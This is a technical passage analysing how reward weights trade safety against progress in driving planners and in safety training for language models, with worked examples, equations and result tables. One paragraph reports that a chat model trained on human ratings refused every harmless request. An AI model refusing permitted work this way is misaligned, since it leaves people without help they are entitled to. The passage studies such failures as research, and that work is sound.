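People's choices contain information about how much progress should offset a collision, which adaptive rules can't get from scores and gradients. If people compare pairs of trajectories, or drive while a system records them, a designer can search for the weights that best explain their choices.

### Fitting weights to choices

The usual model for paired comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. With a weighted sum inside, it gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

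$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,(r_i^A - r_i^B)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Fitting means finding the weights that minimise the loss, which is the average of −log *P* over the choices people made. The scores and choices are fixed before fitting starts, so a smaller weight lowers the loss only if it makes the model predict the choices better. With every weight at zero, the model gives each choice a probability of one half, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693.

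For a comparison in which the person chose A, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -(1 - P)\,(r_i^A - r_i^B)$$

A gradient step therefore raises the weight on safety when the chosen option was the safer one, and the increase is largest when the model had given the other option a high probability. Unlike in joint training, adding a constant to every safety score has no effect, because the constant cancels in the difference between the two options' scores.

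Take the cyclist again. Staying behind scores 0.4 higher on safety and 0.5 lower on progress than squeezing past. Suppose 80 people out of 100 prefer to stay behind. Many pairs of weights would predict 80%, so we need a second comparison. On a wider road, staying behind is safer by only 0.1 and still costs 0.5 in progress, and 30 people out of 100 prefer it. Setting the weighted differences equal to the log-odds gives

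$$0.4\,w_s - 0.5\,w_p = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386, \qquad 0.1\,w_s - 0.5\,w_p = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = -0.847$$

The learned weights are 7.4 for safety and 3.2 for progress, or 0.70 and 0.30 after rescaling to sum to one. The average loss is 0.556. With the safety weight fixed at zero, the lowest achievable loss is 0.688, which is hardly better than guessing.

The weights in this example can be estimated because people disagreed. If all 100 had stayed behind on both roads, any safety weight more than five times the progress weight would rank both pairs correctly, and the loss would keep falling as the weights grew. We could infer from their choices that the ratio is above 5, but not whether it is 6 or 6,000. This is a problem for safety because people tend to agree about the worst outcomes. If the options in every pair are equally safe, the safety weight gets no gradient and stays at its initial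 value.

### Fitted and hand-set weights at OpenAI

The most direct comparison of fitted and hand-set weights comes from language models. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones. They started from a reward model that graded only helpfulness, and added a weighted sum of rule features:

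$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Most of the features φ_i are another language model's estimates of the probability that a response has some property, such as a short apology, a judgmental remark or disallowed content. Others combine these estimates into the probability that the response belongs to a broad class, such as "ideal". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse firmly or refuse gently.

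The outside evidence here is a written policy rather than a set of human choices. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of different quality, and the policy's rules ranked them. For each pair of responses with different ranks, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(\text{worse}) - R(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Setting the rule weights to zero would leave only the helpfulness score, which did not separate good refusals from disallowed content, so the loss would stay high. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

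For comparison, Mu and colleagues also set the weights for the five response classes by hand: 1 for an ideal response, ⅓ for one with minor style faults, −⅓ for an unacceptable one or an illogical one, and −1 for one with disallowed content. They also tried weights ten times as large. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the first two result columns.

| Rule weights | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style | F1 |
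|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1% |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9% |

(The paper's appendix seems to have the headings of the first two columns switched, since as printed they contradict its text.)

The F1 scores differ by about one standard error, so the fitted weights have no clear advantage on that measure. But the larger hand-set weights cut unsafe responses from 5.5% to 1.4% and raised needless refusals from 6.3% to 12.3%, and both differences are about three standard errors. The larger hand-set weights are the better choice if one percentage point of unsafe responses is more than about 1.5 times as bad as one point of needless refusals, which seems easily true for requests about weapons or self-harm.

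The fitting procedure could not account for this, because a ranking gives the order of the responses but not how much better one is than another. The loss requires the higher-ranked response to lead by 1 whether the other response is a slightly judgmental refusal or instructions for making a bomb.

Fitting the weights helped most with their scale. The two hand-set versions have the same ratios among the rules, but one set of weights is ten times larger relative to the helpfulness score. The smaller weights barely affected the style of refusals. The fitted weights were a workable size because the loss includes the helpfulness score, which the rules have to outweigh. Another fixed setting, which the appendix lists without explanation, answered only 83.5% of harmless requests, with an F1 of 89.5%.

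Human ratings caused more problems than either kind of rule weight. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on them scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. They traced this to the comparisons for harmless requests. Only a third of these included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model was trained on too little evidence that refusing could be wrong. The safety ratings caused this failure even though they made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. After the researchers added refusals by hand and retrained, human evaluators found no unsafe responses from the largest model, but it answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The corresponding model trained with fitted rule weights was 97.3% safe and answered 97.0% of harmless requests.

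### Weighting the scores of a reward model

Other work has applied learned weights to reward models with several outputs, or heads, that each score one attribute of a response. ArmoRM (Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines its heads' scores using a gating network, a small neural network that chooses the weights separately for each input. The gating network can put more weight on correctness for a history question and more on safety for a question about medication. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArmoRM's training data included 585,400 samples for the attribute scores and just over a million for the gating network.

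Training a gate on human choices doesn't push it to favour an easy attribute, for the same reason as in the two-road example. But the gate could learn to give safety almost no weight on prompts that look harmless, and a designer would have no single list of weights to check. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to gating networks partly for this lack of transparency, and propose a formula that needs no training.

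They had a large language model rate responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, across about 70,000 pairs in which people had already chosen the better response. For each rule they calculated the entropy *H_k* of its ratings, which is highest when every rating is equally common. The weights are

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

Rules with high entropy were worse at picking the response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one of the two source datasets, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both together, though each figure is based on only ten rules.

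The table gives the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The last column averages five tests, and the other two tests differed by at most one point.

| Weights on the ten rules | Dangerous or improper requests (Do Not Answer) | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
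| Equal | 79.4 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Gating network | 77.2 | 98.0 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Entropy formula | 91.9 | 98.1 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

Nearly all the gain comes from one test, and the gating network was slightly better at recognising harmless requests. With a different base model, the entropy formula scored 83.1, random weights 80.6 and equal weights 77.7, so equal weights were a weak baseline there. The results have no error bars.

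Li and colleagues support the formula with a theorem, but it shows only that a rule gets almost no gradient in a Bradley–Terry fit if it does not rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones. They call such a rule "maximally entropic", though a rule could have maximum entropy, with ratings spread evenly over the whole scale, and still always rate the preferred response higher. A fit to human choices would give that rule a large weight, even though the entropy formula would give it a small one.

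For rare harms, the formula happens to err in a helpful direction. Using natural logarithms, a collision score that fails 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.056, and a comfort score spread evenly over ten levels has one of 2.30. The formula therefore gives the collision score about three times the weight. But this is because failures are rare, and the weight would shrink if the car began to crash more often and the designer recalculated the entropy.

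Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the attribute scores themselves. Ratings on several attributes are expensive to collect, so models trained only on them tend to be weak, whereas preferences between two responses are plentiful. Their model has a shared network with two heads, one trained on preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss and the other trained to predict the attribute ratings. Training minimises the plain sum of the two losses, so both keep a fixed, equal weight.

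One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 40,000 preferences and the smaller of two sets of attribute ratings. The average of the attribute scores ranked 79.9% of RewardBench pairs correctly, up from 66.0% when the attribute head was trained alone, and accuracy on safety rose from 54.3% to 83.6%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the preference head's overall accuracy also rose, from 64.2% to 71.0%, and its accuracy on safety rose from 66.2% to 81.1%.

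Zhang and colleagues then added a gating network like ArmoRM's. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, against 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same attribute ratings, but the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 preferences. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.4, the same as ArmoRM, which used about 16 times as much data.

They also prove, under certain assumptions, that a high score from the preference head guarantees a minimum for the average attribute score. One assumption is that the two kinds of score are positively related. The guarantee is of limited use for safety, because the average can be high even when the score for one attribute is very low. A higher guaranteed minimum also doesn't mean that the average itself is higher.

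### Weights from expert driving

In driving, recordings of human drivers are easier to get than comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car joining a congested freeway. Recordings of drivers on similar ramps can show how a typical driver balances safety against speed, so nobody has to write the reward by hand.

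A common version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, gives each trajectory τ a probability that grows with its reward:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_i w_i\,r_i(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(\sum_i w_i\,r_i(\tau')\big)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the trajectories the driver could have taken. If there are only two, the expression is the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting raises the weight on a dimension when the expert scored higher on it than the model's trajectories do on average, and lowers it when the expert scored lower. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that these methods assume the demonstrations are optimal or nearly optimal for the hidden reward.

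The weak point for safety is that experts rarely come near a crash. Suppose that each recorded scene has ten possible trajectories, one of which ends in a crash, and the other nine are equally good. The expert never crashes. With a weight of *w* on avoiding the crash, the model crashes with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{-w}}{9 + e^{-w}}$$

The crash probability *p* is about one in 1,300 scenes at *w* = 5 and about one in 198,000 at *w* = 10. If each scene lasts four seconds, a model with the lower weight crashes every hour and a half. But it has a 47% chance of getting through 1,000 scenes without a crash, so 1,000 crash-free demonstrations are only about twice as likely under the higher weight. The gradient that raises *w* equals *p*, so it shrinks as the weight grows, and the final weight depends largely on when training stops.

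Adding more data helps only slowly. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3*N* kilometres without a crash to show with 95% confidence that crashes are no more frequent than one in *N* kilometres. The earlier estimate for a sober teenage driver was 75,000 km per collision, so the recordings would have to cover about 225,000 km. Including recorded crashes would lower the safety weight if the method assumes drivers do what they want, because it would treat a crash as a preference.

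A graded score, such as the clearance to other road users, provides much more information for fitting the weight, because drivers choose a clearance all the time. But the fitted weight then reflects how much room people like in ordinary traffic. The penalty it gives near-collisions depends on the shape of the risk formula, which the designer chooses.

*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) learns the weights from recordings of human driving at two American intersections without traffic lights. The cost has terms for reaching the goal, smoothness, efficiency and safety. A neural network proposes a trajectory for each car, and an optimiser refines it to lower the cost. Training adjusts the network and the weights to bring the refined trajectories closer to the recorded ones. It therefore favours a smaller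 safety weight only if that makes the planned driving more like the human driving.

The four global weights started at 1 and finished between 0.991 and 1.019, with safety at 0.998 at one intersection and 0.999 at the other. Chen and colleagues explain that equal weights were close to the best trade-off because they had already put the cost terms on a similar scale. They add that the model is sensitive to the proportions between the terms rather than their absolute size, and that moving any one weight away from 1 brings no benefit.

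This may be right, but weights would also stay near their starting values if the data barely constrained them. The global safety weight is especially hard to determine because the model multiplies it by a second safety weight for each driver, so doubling the first and halving the second leaves every cost unchanged. The data may not constrain the other weights tightly either. When Chen and colleagues removed the smoothness and efficiency terms, the average position error at the first intersection rose only from 0.25 to 0.27. The paper reports no runs with starting weights such as 0.2 or 5, which would help separate the two explanations because well-constrained weights should return to about 1.

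The weights for individual drivers did vary. Faster cars mostly had low safety weights and slow cars high ones, which Chen and colleagues interpret as aggressive and cautious styles. These weights describe how people drive, so a designer would still have to decide whose style to copy. The collision test cannot show whether the learned weights are safe enough. The paper counts coming within three metres of another car as a collision. The planner had no collisions on the test scenes, but neither did three of the seven methods it was compared with.

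Designers can also use demonstrations to guide ordinary behaviour and set the safety weight by hand. The reward in *SoftCTRL* (2024) penalises a car for departing from the recorded position and heading, with a weight of 1 on each. It also penalises collisions with a weight of 20, which equals the largest position penalty the reward allows.

### Choosing the weights by a separate score

Two-level training uses neither the combined loss nor a direct fit to choices. An inner level trains the policy with given weights, and an outer level changes the weights to improve a separate score *V*:

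$$\max_w \; V\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

The search over trial runs described earlier is the simplest version. Other versions estimate how a small change in each weight would affect *V*, then follow that gradient. *V* depends on the weights only through the policy, so shrinking a weight helps only if the resulting policy scores better.

Mu and colleagues describe a way to avoid training a policy for every set of weights. Their inner loop fits the rule weights, and their outer loop checks whether the resulting reward ranks held-out responses correctly before any policy has trained on it. If it doesn't, they change the features or the form of the reward. This check revealed problems with the model that judged the features. For harmless requests, the reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons with the smallest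 such model, and in 1.5% with the largest.

The outer score also has to use different data from the final evaluation. Li and colleagues warn that some earlier work searched for weights on the benchmark itself, which risks leaking test data into the reward.

If the outer score underrates a rare harm, the search will too. Suppose a designer uses PDMS as the outer score. One set of weights gives a planner that collides in 1% of scenes and makes 80% of the possible progress, and another gives 2% and 90%. With full marks on everything else, their scores are

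$$0.99 \times \frac{4 + 5 + 2}{12} = 0.908, \qquad 0.98 \times \frac{4.5 + 5 + 2}{12} = 0.939$$

The search picks the planner that crashes twice as often, and would still pick it at any collision rate below 5.3%. A collision reduces the score for its own scene to zero, but because scores are averaged over scenes, progress in other scenes can make up for it. EvaDrive's aggressive weights fit this pattern, with the best PDMS of the four hand-set options but the worst collision score.

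Knox and colleagues' test for training rewards also works on an outer score. A car that never moves but gets full marks for everything except progress has a PDMS of 7/12, or 0.583. A car that makes full progress scores higher as long as it crashes in fewer than 41.7% of scenes. At 10 metres per second, a four-second scene covers 40 metres, so the break-even rate is one collision every 96 metres. PDMS may still rank good planners sensibly, but a planner optimised for PDMS alone would gain little from avoiding the last few collisions.

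Even an outer score with a severe collision penalty can miss a harm that is too rare to appear reliably in the validation set. A planner that crashes in one scene in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 validation scenes without a crash. If a search tries 36 sets of weights that all have this crash rate, about 13 will record no crashes by luck. The more severe the penalty, the more likely the search is to choose one of those 13, even though they are no safer than the rest.

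## Keeping safety from being traded away

A weight on safety determines how much a collision lowers the reward, but it doesn't limit how many collisions happen. The resulting collision rate depends on the traffic, what the policy has learned and the scale of the other parts of the reward. Many people would rather fix the level of risk first and let the car make as much progress as it can within that limit.

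*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common reason for protecting safety, that automated vehicles "cannot risk collisions simply to minimize travel time". All driving carries some risk, so applying this literally would rule out driving. A designer can instead restrict the trade between safety and other goals by putting bounds on the weights, capping the average harm, ranking safety above everything else, or withholding the reward from any trajectory that fails a safety test.

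### Floors and catalogues

If training adjusts the weights, a designer can stop the safety weight from collapsing by adding a floor *f* to the softmax:

$$w_{\text{safety}} = f + (1-f)\,\frac{e^{a_{\text{safety}}}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad w_i = (1-f)\,\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}} \;\text{ for the others}$$

With *f* = 0.3, safety keeps at least 30% of the weight however the parameters change. If the safety score drops by 0.1, the weighted sum rises only if the other scores gain at least 0.043. But joint training still favours objectives with low losses, so it will tend to push the weight on a difficult safety objective down to the floor, which then works like a hand-set weight.

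The floor guarantees much less about behaviour. Suppose staying behind the cyclist scores 0.4 higher on safety than squeezing past, 0.5 lower on progress, and the same on comfort. If safety has a weight of 0.3 and comfort has the other 0.7, the car stays behind. If progress has the 0.7 instead, the car squeezes past, because the gain in progress adds 0.35 to the reward and the loss in safety subtracts only 0.12. The floor would have to be above about 0.56 to make the car wait in both cases. The effect of a given weight also depends on the shape of the trade-off between the safety score *s* and the progress score *p*. With weights of 0.3 on safety and 0.7 on progress, the best policy scores 0.39 on safety if the attainable pairs satisfy *s*² + *p*² = 1, but only about 0.0002 on the flatter curve *s*^1.1 + *p*^1.1 = 1.

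Even a very large safety weight may not keep safety from being traded away. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model with three quarters of the weight fixed on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and driving in the right direction. On difficult scenes from the second version of NAVSIM, the car stayed on the drivable surface 78.9% of the time before this training and 62.5% after it. Collision avoidance fell from 95.3% to 89.1%, while progress rose from 83.6 to 96.8. The combined fall in the three safety scores was probably larger than the gain in everything else, so on these scenes training may have lowered even the weighted sum, which a minimum safety weight cannot prevent.

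A stronger restriction is to allow only weights that have produced acceptable behaviour. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, did this for a simulated Volkswagen van following a racing line. The van's controller repeatedly plans the next three seconds of motion, and seven parameters set the balance between position, speed, smoothness and penalties for exceeding limits. An automated search tried 450 settings of these parameters, rejected any that broke the acceleration limits or let the van stray too far from the line, and condensed the best of the remaining settings into a catalogue of 26. A policy then picks one setting from the catalogue every 1.6 seconds.

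Before any training, the policy chose weights that followed the line about as well as weights tuned by an expert. After training, it balanced position and speed errors better than any single set of weights in the catalogue, including on a track not used in the search or the training.

Zarrouki and colleagues call every choice safe because every set of weights passed the test, but the search tested each set alone, and switching between controllers that are stable separately can make a vehicle unstable. The experiment also had no traffic, and a change to the controller's model of the vehicle requires new weights. The policy that chooses among the sets also needs a sound reward. They warn that a policy can keep its sideways error small by standing still, so their reward also depends on matching the target speed. If the policy chose weights to lower the combined loss that those weights define,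 it would pick the most lenient set in the catalogue.

### Caps on the expected cost

Constrained training replaces the safety weight with a limit. Let *J_R* be the expected reward for progress, *J_C* the expected safety cost, such as the share of trips with a collision, and *d* the cap. The problem is to maximise *J_R* subject to *J_C* ≤ *d*. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, and forms

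$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big)$$

The policy's updates raise this quantity and the multiplier's updates lower it. The derivative with respect to λ is −(*J_C* − *d*), so a step of size η gives

$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

At any moment the policy trains on a weighted sum of safety and progress, with λ/(1 + λ) of the weight on safety. Suppose the crash rate is capped at 1% of trips, the planner crashes on 3%, and η is 10. Each update adds 0.2 to λ, so ten updates take it from 1 to 3 and raise safety's share from 0.50 to 0.75. If the crash rate then drops to 0.5%, λ falls by 0.05 per update.

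Jointly trained weights move in the opposite direction, because more collisions raise the safety loss, which lowers the weight on safety. The multiplier avoids this because it is updated to increase the loss that the policy is trained to reduce. Minimax weights are updated the same way, but they depend on how safety compares with the other objectives, while a multiplier depends on how safety compares with its own cap. The imitation planner behind EvaDrive collided in more than 2% of scenes. A 1% cap on collisions would therefore raise the weight on safety, while a rule that gives more weight to low-scoring objectives would raise the weight on progress.

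A cap still implies an exchange rate between progress and safety. At the best policy that meets the cap, λ is the progress the car would gain per unit increase in the cap. But the designer chooses only the cap, and training finds the rate. If the progress scores are doubled, the best λ doubles and the driving stays the same.

However, the cap applies to an average. In the earlier example with a parked car (policy A) and a reckless one (policy C), if the cost is one minus the safety score, a cap of 0.1 permits reckless driving on one trip in ten.

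### Caps in language models and driving

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied this method to language models trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. From these judgments, one model learned a helpfulness reward and another learned a cost that is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

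Dai and colleagues wanted the cost of every response to be at most zero. They found this too hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they capped the average instead, with an adjustable safety margin. Without a margin, a model whose responses cost −1 nine times in ten and +5 the tenth time has an average of −0.4, so it meets the cap even though a tenth of its responses are harmful.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier was only part of the cause, because the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. In a more direct comparison, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier. Dai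 and colleagues tried nothing between 2 and 5, so a better fixed penalty may exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its cap.

The test by Girgis and colleagues is more relevant to driving. They set a 1% cap on each of three failures (collisions, leaving the drivable surface and driving in the wrong direction) and used the other NAVSIM scores as the reward. Every run in the table started from the same model, which had learned to imitate human drivers. The first four result columns are for real scenes, and the last is for synthetic scenes that test whether the car can correct a mistake.

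| Training | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | Total score | Total, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 44.4 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 89.1 | 62.5 | 96.8 | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, separate normalisation | 93.2 | 76.5 | 89.0 | 62.3 | 38.5 |
| GRPO, total score as the reward | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
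| GRPO with caps | 95.5 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 74.3 | 43.6 |
| GRPO with caps, separate normalisation | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
| PPO with caps | 98.6 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 53.6 |

The capped runs had the best total scores on real scenes, and their main loss was in progress. But none of them reached the 99% target for avoiding collisions or staying on the drivable surface. The test scenes were harder than the training scenes, so a cap that holds in training may not hold on other scenes. The comparison also gave fixed weights little chance to do well, because Girgis and colleagues tried only one tuned setting. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs.

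Separate normalisation matters more when the weights are multipliers. Without it, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum, but the car still missed the drivable-area target and progress kept rising. A likely reason is that GRPO's normalisation cancels the small weight on progress in any group whose trajectories all pass the safety tests. With separate normalisation, the drivable-area score improved within about 1,000 steps. At about step 2,500, collisions worsened and their multiplier rose sharply, which shows that a multiplier responds only after the harm has increased.

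Caps also helped with a hard objective in mathematics. Girgis and colleagues rewarded language models for short answers to school problems and set required rates for correctness and formatting. With caps, a 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, though its answers were about twice as long.

### Caps that cannot be met, and multipliers that oscillate

Suppose a collision is unavoidable in 2% of the training scenes and the cap is 1%. The violation never falls below 0.01, so with η at 10 the multiplier grows by at least 0.1 at every update. After 1,000 updates it is at least 100, and progress has less than 1% of the weight. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that convergence depends on a Slater-type condition. Such a condition usually requires that some policy can stay strictly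 below every cap, which is impossible when the cap is zero collisions.

A multiplier that keeps growing can be a useful warning. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) learns a separate multiplier for each state of the road. Zero means the car is safe, a finite positive value means it is at the limit, and an infinite value means no available behaviour meets the constraint. The method treats any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite.

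Oscillation has a different cause, which is that the multiplier λ accumulates past violations and so stays high for a while after the car has met the cap. The car becomes too cautious, λ falls, and collisions return. If only the parked and reckless policies are available, this cycle never ends. The reckless policy scores 1 − λ and the parked one scores 0, so the best policy switches abruptly when λ crosses 1. With a cap of 0.1 and a step size η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 on each reckless update and falls by 0.01 on each parked one. The car therefore meets the cap on average over training by being reckless about a tenth of the time, but the finished policy is whichever of the two was in use when training stopped.

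*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) reduces this overshoot with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. With *e* for the violation *J_C* − *d*, the usual form is

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,e + K_I \textstyle\sum e + K_D\,\Delta e\big)$$

The three terms respond to the current violation, the accumulated violation and the latest change. If collisions are already falling, the third term lowers λ before the cap is met. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, which can't oscillate, but the designer has to make it large enough to outweigh whatever the policy gains by breaking the cap.

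Some update rules also respond slowly to new violations after a long safe period. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that process images, adds αλ*J_C* to the logarithm of λ, where α is a learning rate and the cap is zero. This keeps λ positive, but if λ has fallen to 0.01, a new violation raises it by only about a hundredth of the percentage it would at λ = 1.

Other methods apply the limit more often than once per average. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a safety layer that replaces each unsafe action with the closest one that meets the limit:

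$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a - \mu\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^{\top} a + c \le d$$

Here μ is the action the policy proposes, *c* is the previous step's cost, and *g* is the predicted effect of the action on the cost. If the policy proposes passing the cyclist at 8 metres per second, *g* is 0.1, *c* is 0.1 and the limit is 0.8, the layer reduces the speed to 7. The layer is only as reliable as its linear prediction of the cost, which may be poor for a sudden swerve.

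### Priority orders

Lexicographic methods compare actions on safety first and use progress only to break ties. With *Q_i*(*a*) for the expected future reward on objective *i* after action *a*, each objective in turn narrows the set of actions:

$$A_i = \Big\{\, a \in A_{i-1} : \; Q_i(a) \ge \max_{b \in A_{i-1}} Q_i(b) - \tau_i \,\Big\}$$

The set *A*₀ contains every action, and τ_i is a tolerance. If τ_i is zero, the car cannot squeeze past the cyclist, because staying behind is safer, however much progress the car would lose.

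But suppose the car can also stop at the kerb, and the network predicts a safety score of 0.999 for stopping and 0.998 for following the cyclist. Under strict priority, the car stops. Progress would almost never affect the choice, because predicted safety scores almost never tie exactly. A tolerance of 0.01 keeps both options, and the car then follows the cyclist because that makes more progress. However, the tolerance again lets the car trade a little safety for progress, and losses of up to 0.01 per decision can add up to 1 over 100 decisions.

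In their review of driving rewards, Abouelazm and colleagues objected that people must tune such thresholds by hand and that a strict order cannot treat two objectives as equally important. They recommended rulebooks, which arrange the objectives in a graph and can leave some pairs unranked. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) later built priorities of this kind into training, with safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

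For each action and objective, their network predicts quantiles of the future reward, which describe its whole distribution. After normalising these values, the method scores action *a* by its average distance from the best value at each quantile:

$$S_i(a) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big|\, Z_{i,k}(a) - \max_b Z_{i,k}(b) \,\Big|$$

The car discards an action if another scores higher on the current objective by more than a tolerance ε. It then compares the remaining actions on the next objective, and picks at random among those left after the last one.

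In Abouelazm and colleagues' method, the difference between two actions' scores is the difference between their average normalised quantiles, because no action can exceed the best value at any quantile. A rare crash therefore counts only through its effect on an average, even though they present the score as a way to compare whole distributions without reducing them to one statistic.

Normalisation also makes the tolerance depend on which other actions are available. Suppose three actions have deterministic safety rewards of 0, −0.01 and −0.05. The gap between the first and the third is 2.3 standard deviations, so the third is excluded at ε = 0.2. If a fourth action with a reward of −1 becomes available, the same gap shrinks to 0.12 standard deviations and the third action is kept.

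The experiment used simulated intersections without traffic lights. The table gives averages over three training runs, with traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum.

| Method | Collisions | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8%, 47.2%, 53.8% | 73.7%, 51.3%, 43.4% |
| Separate predictions, averaged | 40.3%, 61.7%, 60.4% | 59.4%, 37.4%, 39.1% |
| Priority order when acting, ε = 0.2 | 13.6%, 27.7%, 33.5% | 81.6%, 64.6%, 61.2% |
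| Priority order when acting and training, ε = 0.2 | 17.5%, 31.4%, 35.3% | 81.6%, 67.9%, 63.7% |
| Priority order when acting and training, ε = 0.4 | 21.7%, 40.3%, 51.2% | 76.3%, 58.0%, 45.5% |

The priority order clearly helped at the tighter tolerance. Separate predictions alone did not help, since averaging them gave the most collisions. Not ranking risk against lane keeping made little difference when training also followed the order.

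Abouelazm and colleagues prefer the version that also applies the priority order in training, which completes more trips in denser traffic. But it has more collisions and, despite fewer road departures, more safety failures overall. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Without the order in training, about 3% to 5% of trips ended in neither success nor a safety failure, perhaps because the car waited until time ran out. Even a car that ranks safety first collided on about a third of trips in the heaviest traffic, because a priority order can only act on the network's predictions.

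A lexicographic method can also use multipliers. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained a simulated car with an adjustable safety coefficient. The coefficient rises when the safety loss exceeds its recent average by more than a set tolerance, and this tolerance shrinks to zero during training. Over three runs, the coefficient settled at about 5.7 times the weight on progress, and the car reached its goal in 98.7% of episodes. When they trained a new car with the weight fixed at 5.7 from the start, it never crashed, but it drove at only 7.5 km/h and never reached the goal.

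This comes close to the fair test of adaptive weights described earlier, although it used the final weight instead of the average. Based on the published averages, the first car did better than the slow one under the same fixed weights, even after allowing for its rare crashes. It earned roughly 0.3 per step on the safety score for lane position and speed, compared with about 0.1 for the slow car, and it made more progress. The slow car was therefore not simply following a reward that favours crawling. Training with the fixed weight had settled on a poor solution, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also concluded. However, on a different and more complex track, a car trained with the same fixed weight reached its goal in 98% of episodes, so changing the weight during training is not always necessary.

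### Gates

A safety gate multiplies the rest of the reward by a pass-or-fail score *G*:

$$R = G \times R_{\text{other}}, \qquad G \in \{0, 1\}$$

No amount of progress can make up for a failure, so this is the strictest of these devices within a single trajectory. Over many trajectories, it can be lenient for the same reason as PDMS. Suppose squeezing past the cyclist earns 0.9 for progress if it succeeds and 0 if it ends in a collision, while staying behind always earns 0.4. Squeezing past has the higher expected reward unless the chance of a collision is above 56%. Subtracting an extra 10 points for a collision lowers that threshold to 4.6%, but the designer is then setting a safety weight by hand again.

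Gates also remove the learning signal when most trajectories fail. If each trajectory has a 90% chance of failing, all eight in a group fail 43% of the time. All eight then get zero reward, so GRPO learns nothing from the group, even if one car barely touched the kerb and another drove into oncoming traffic.

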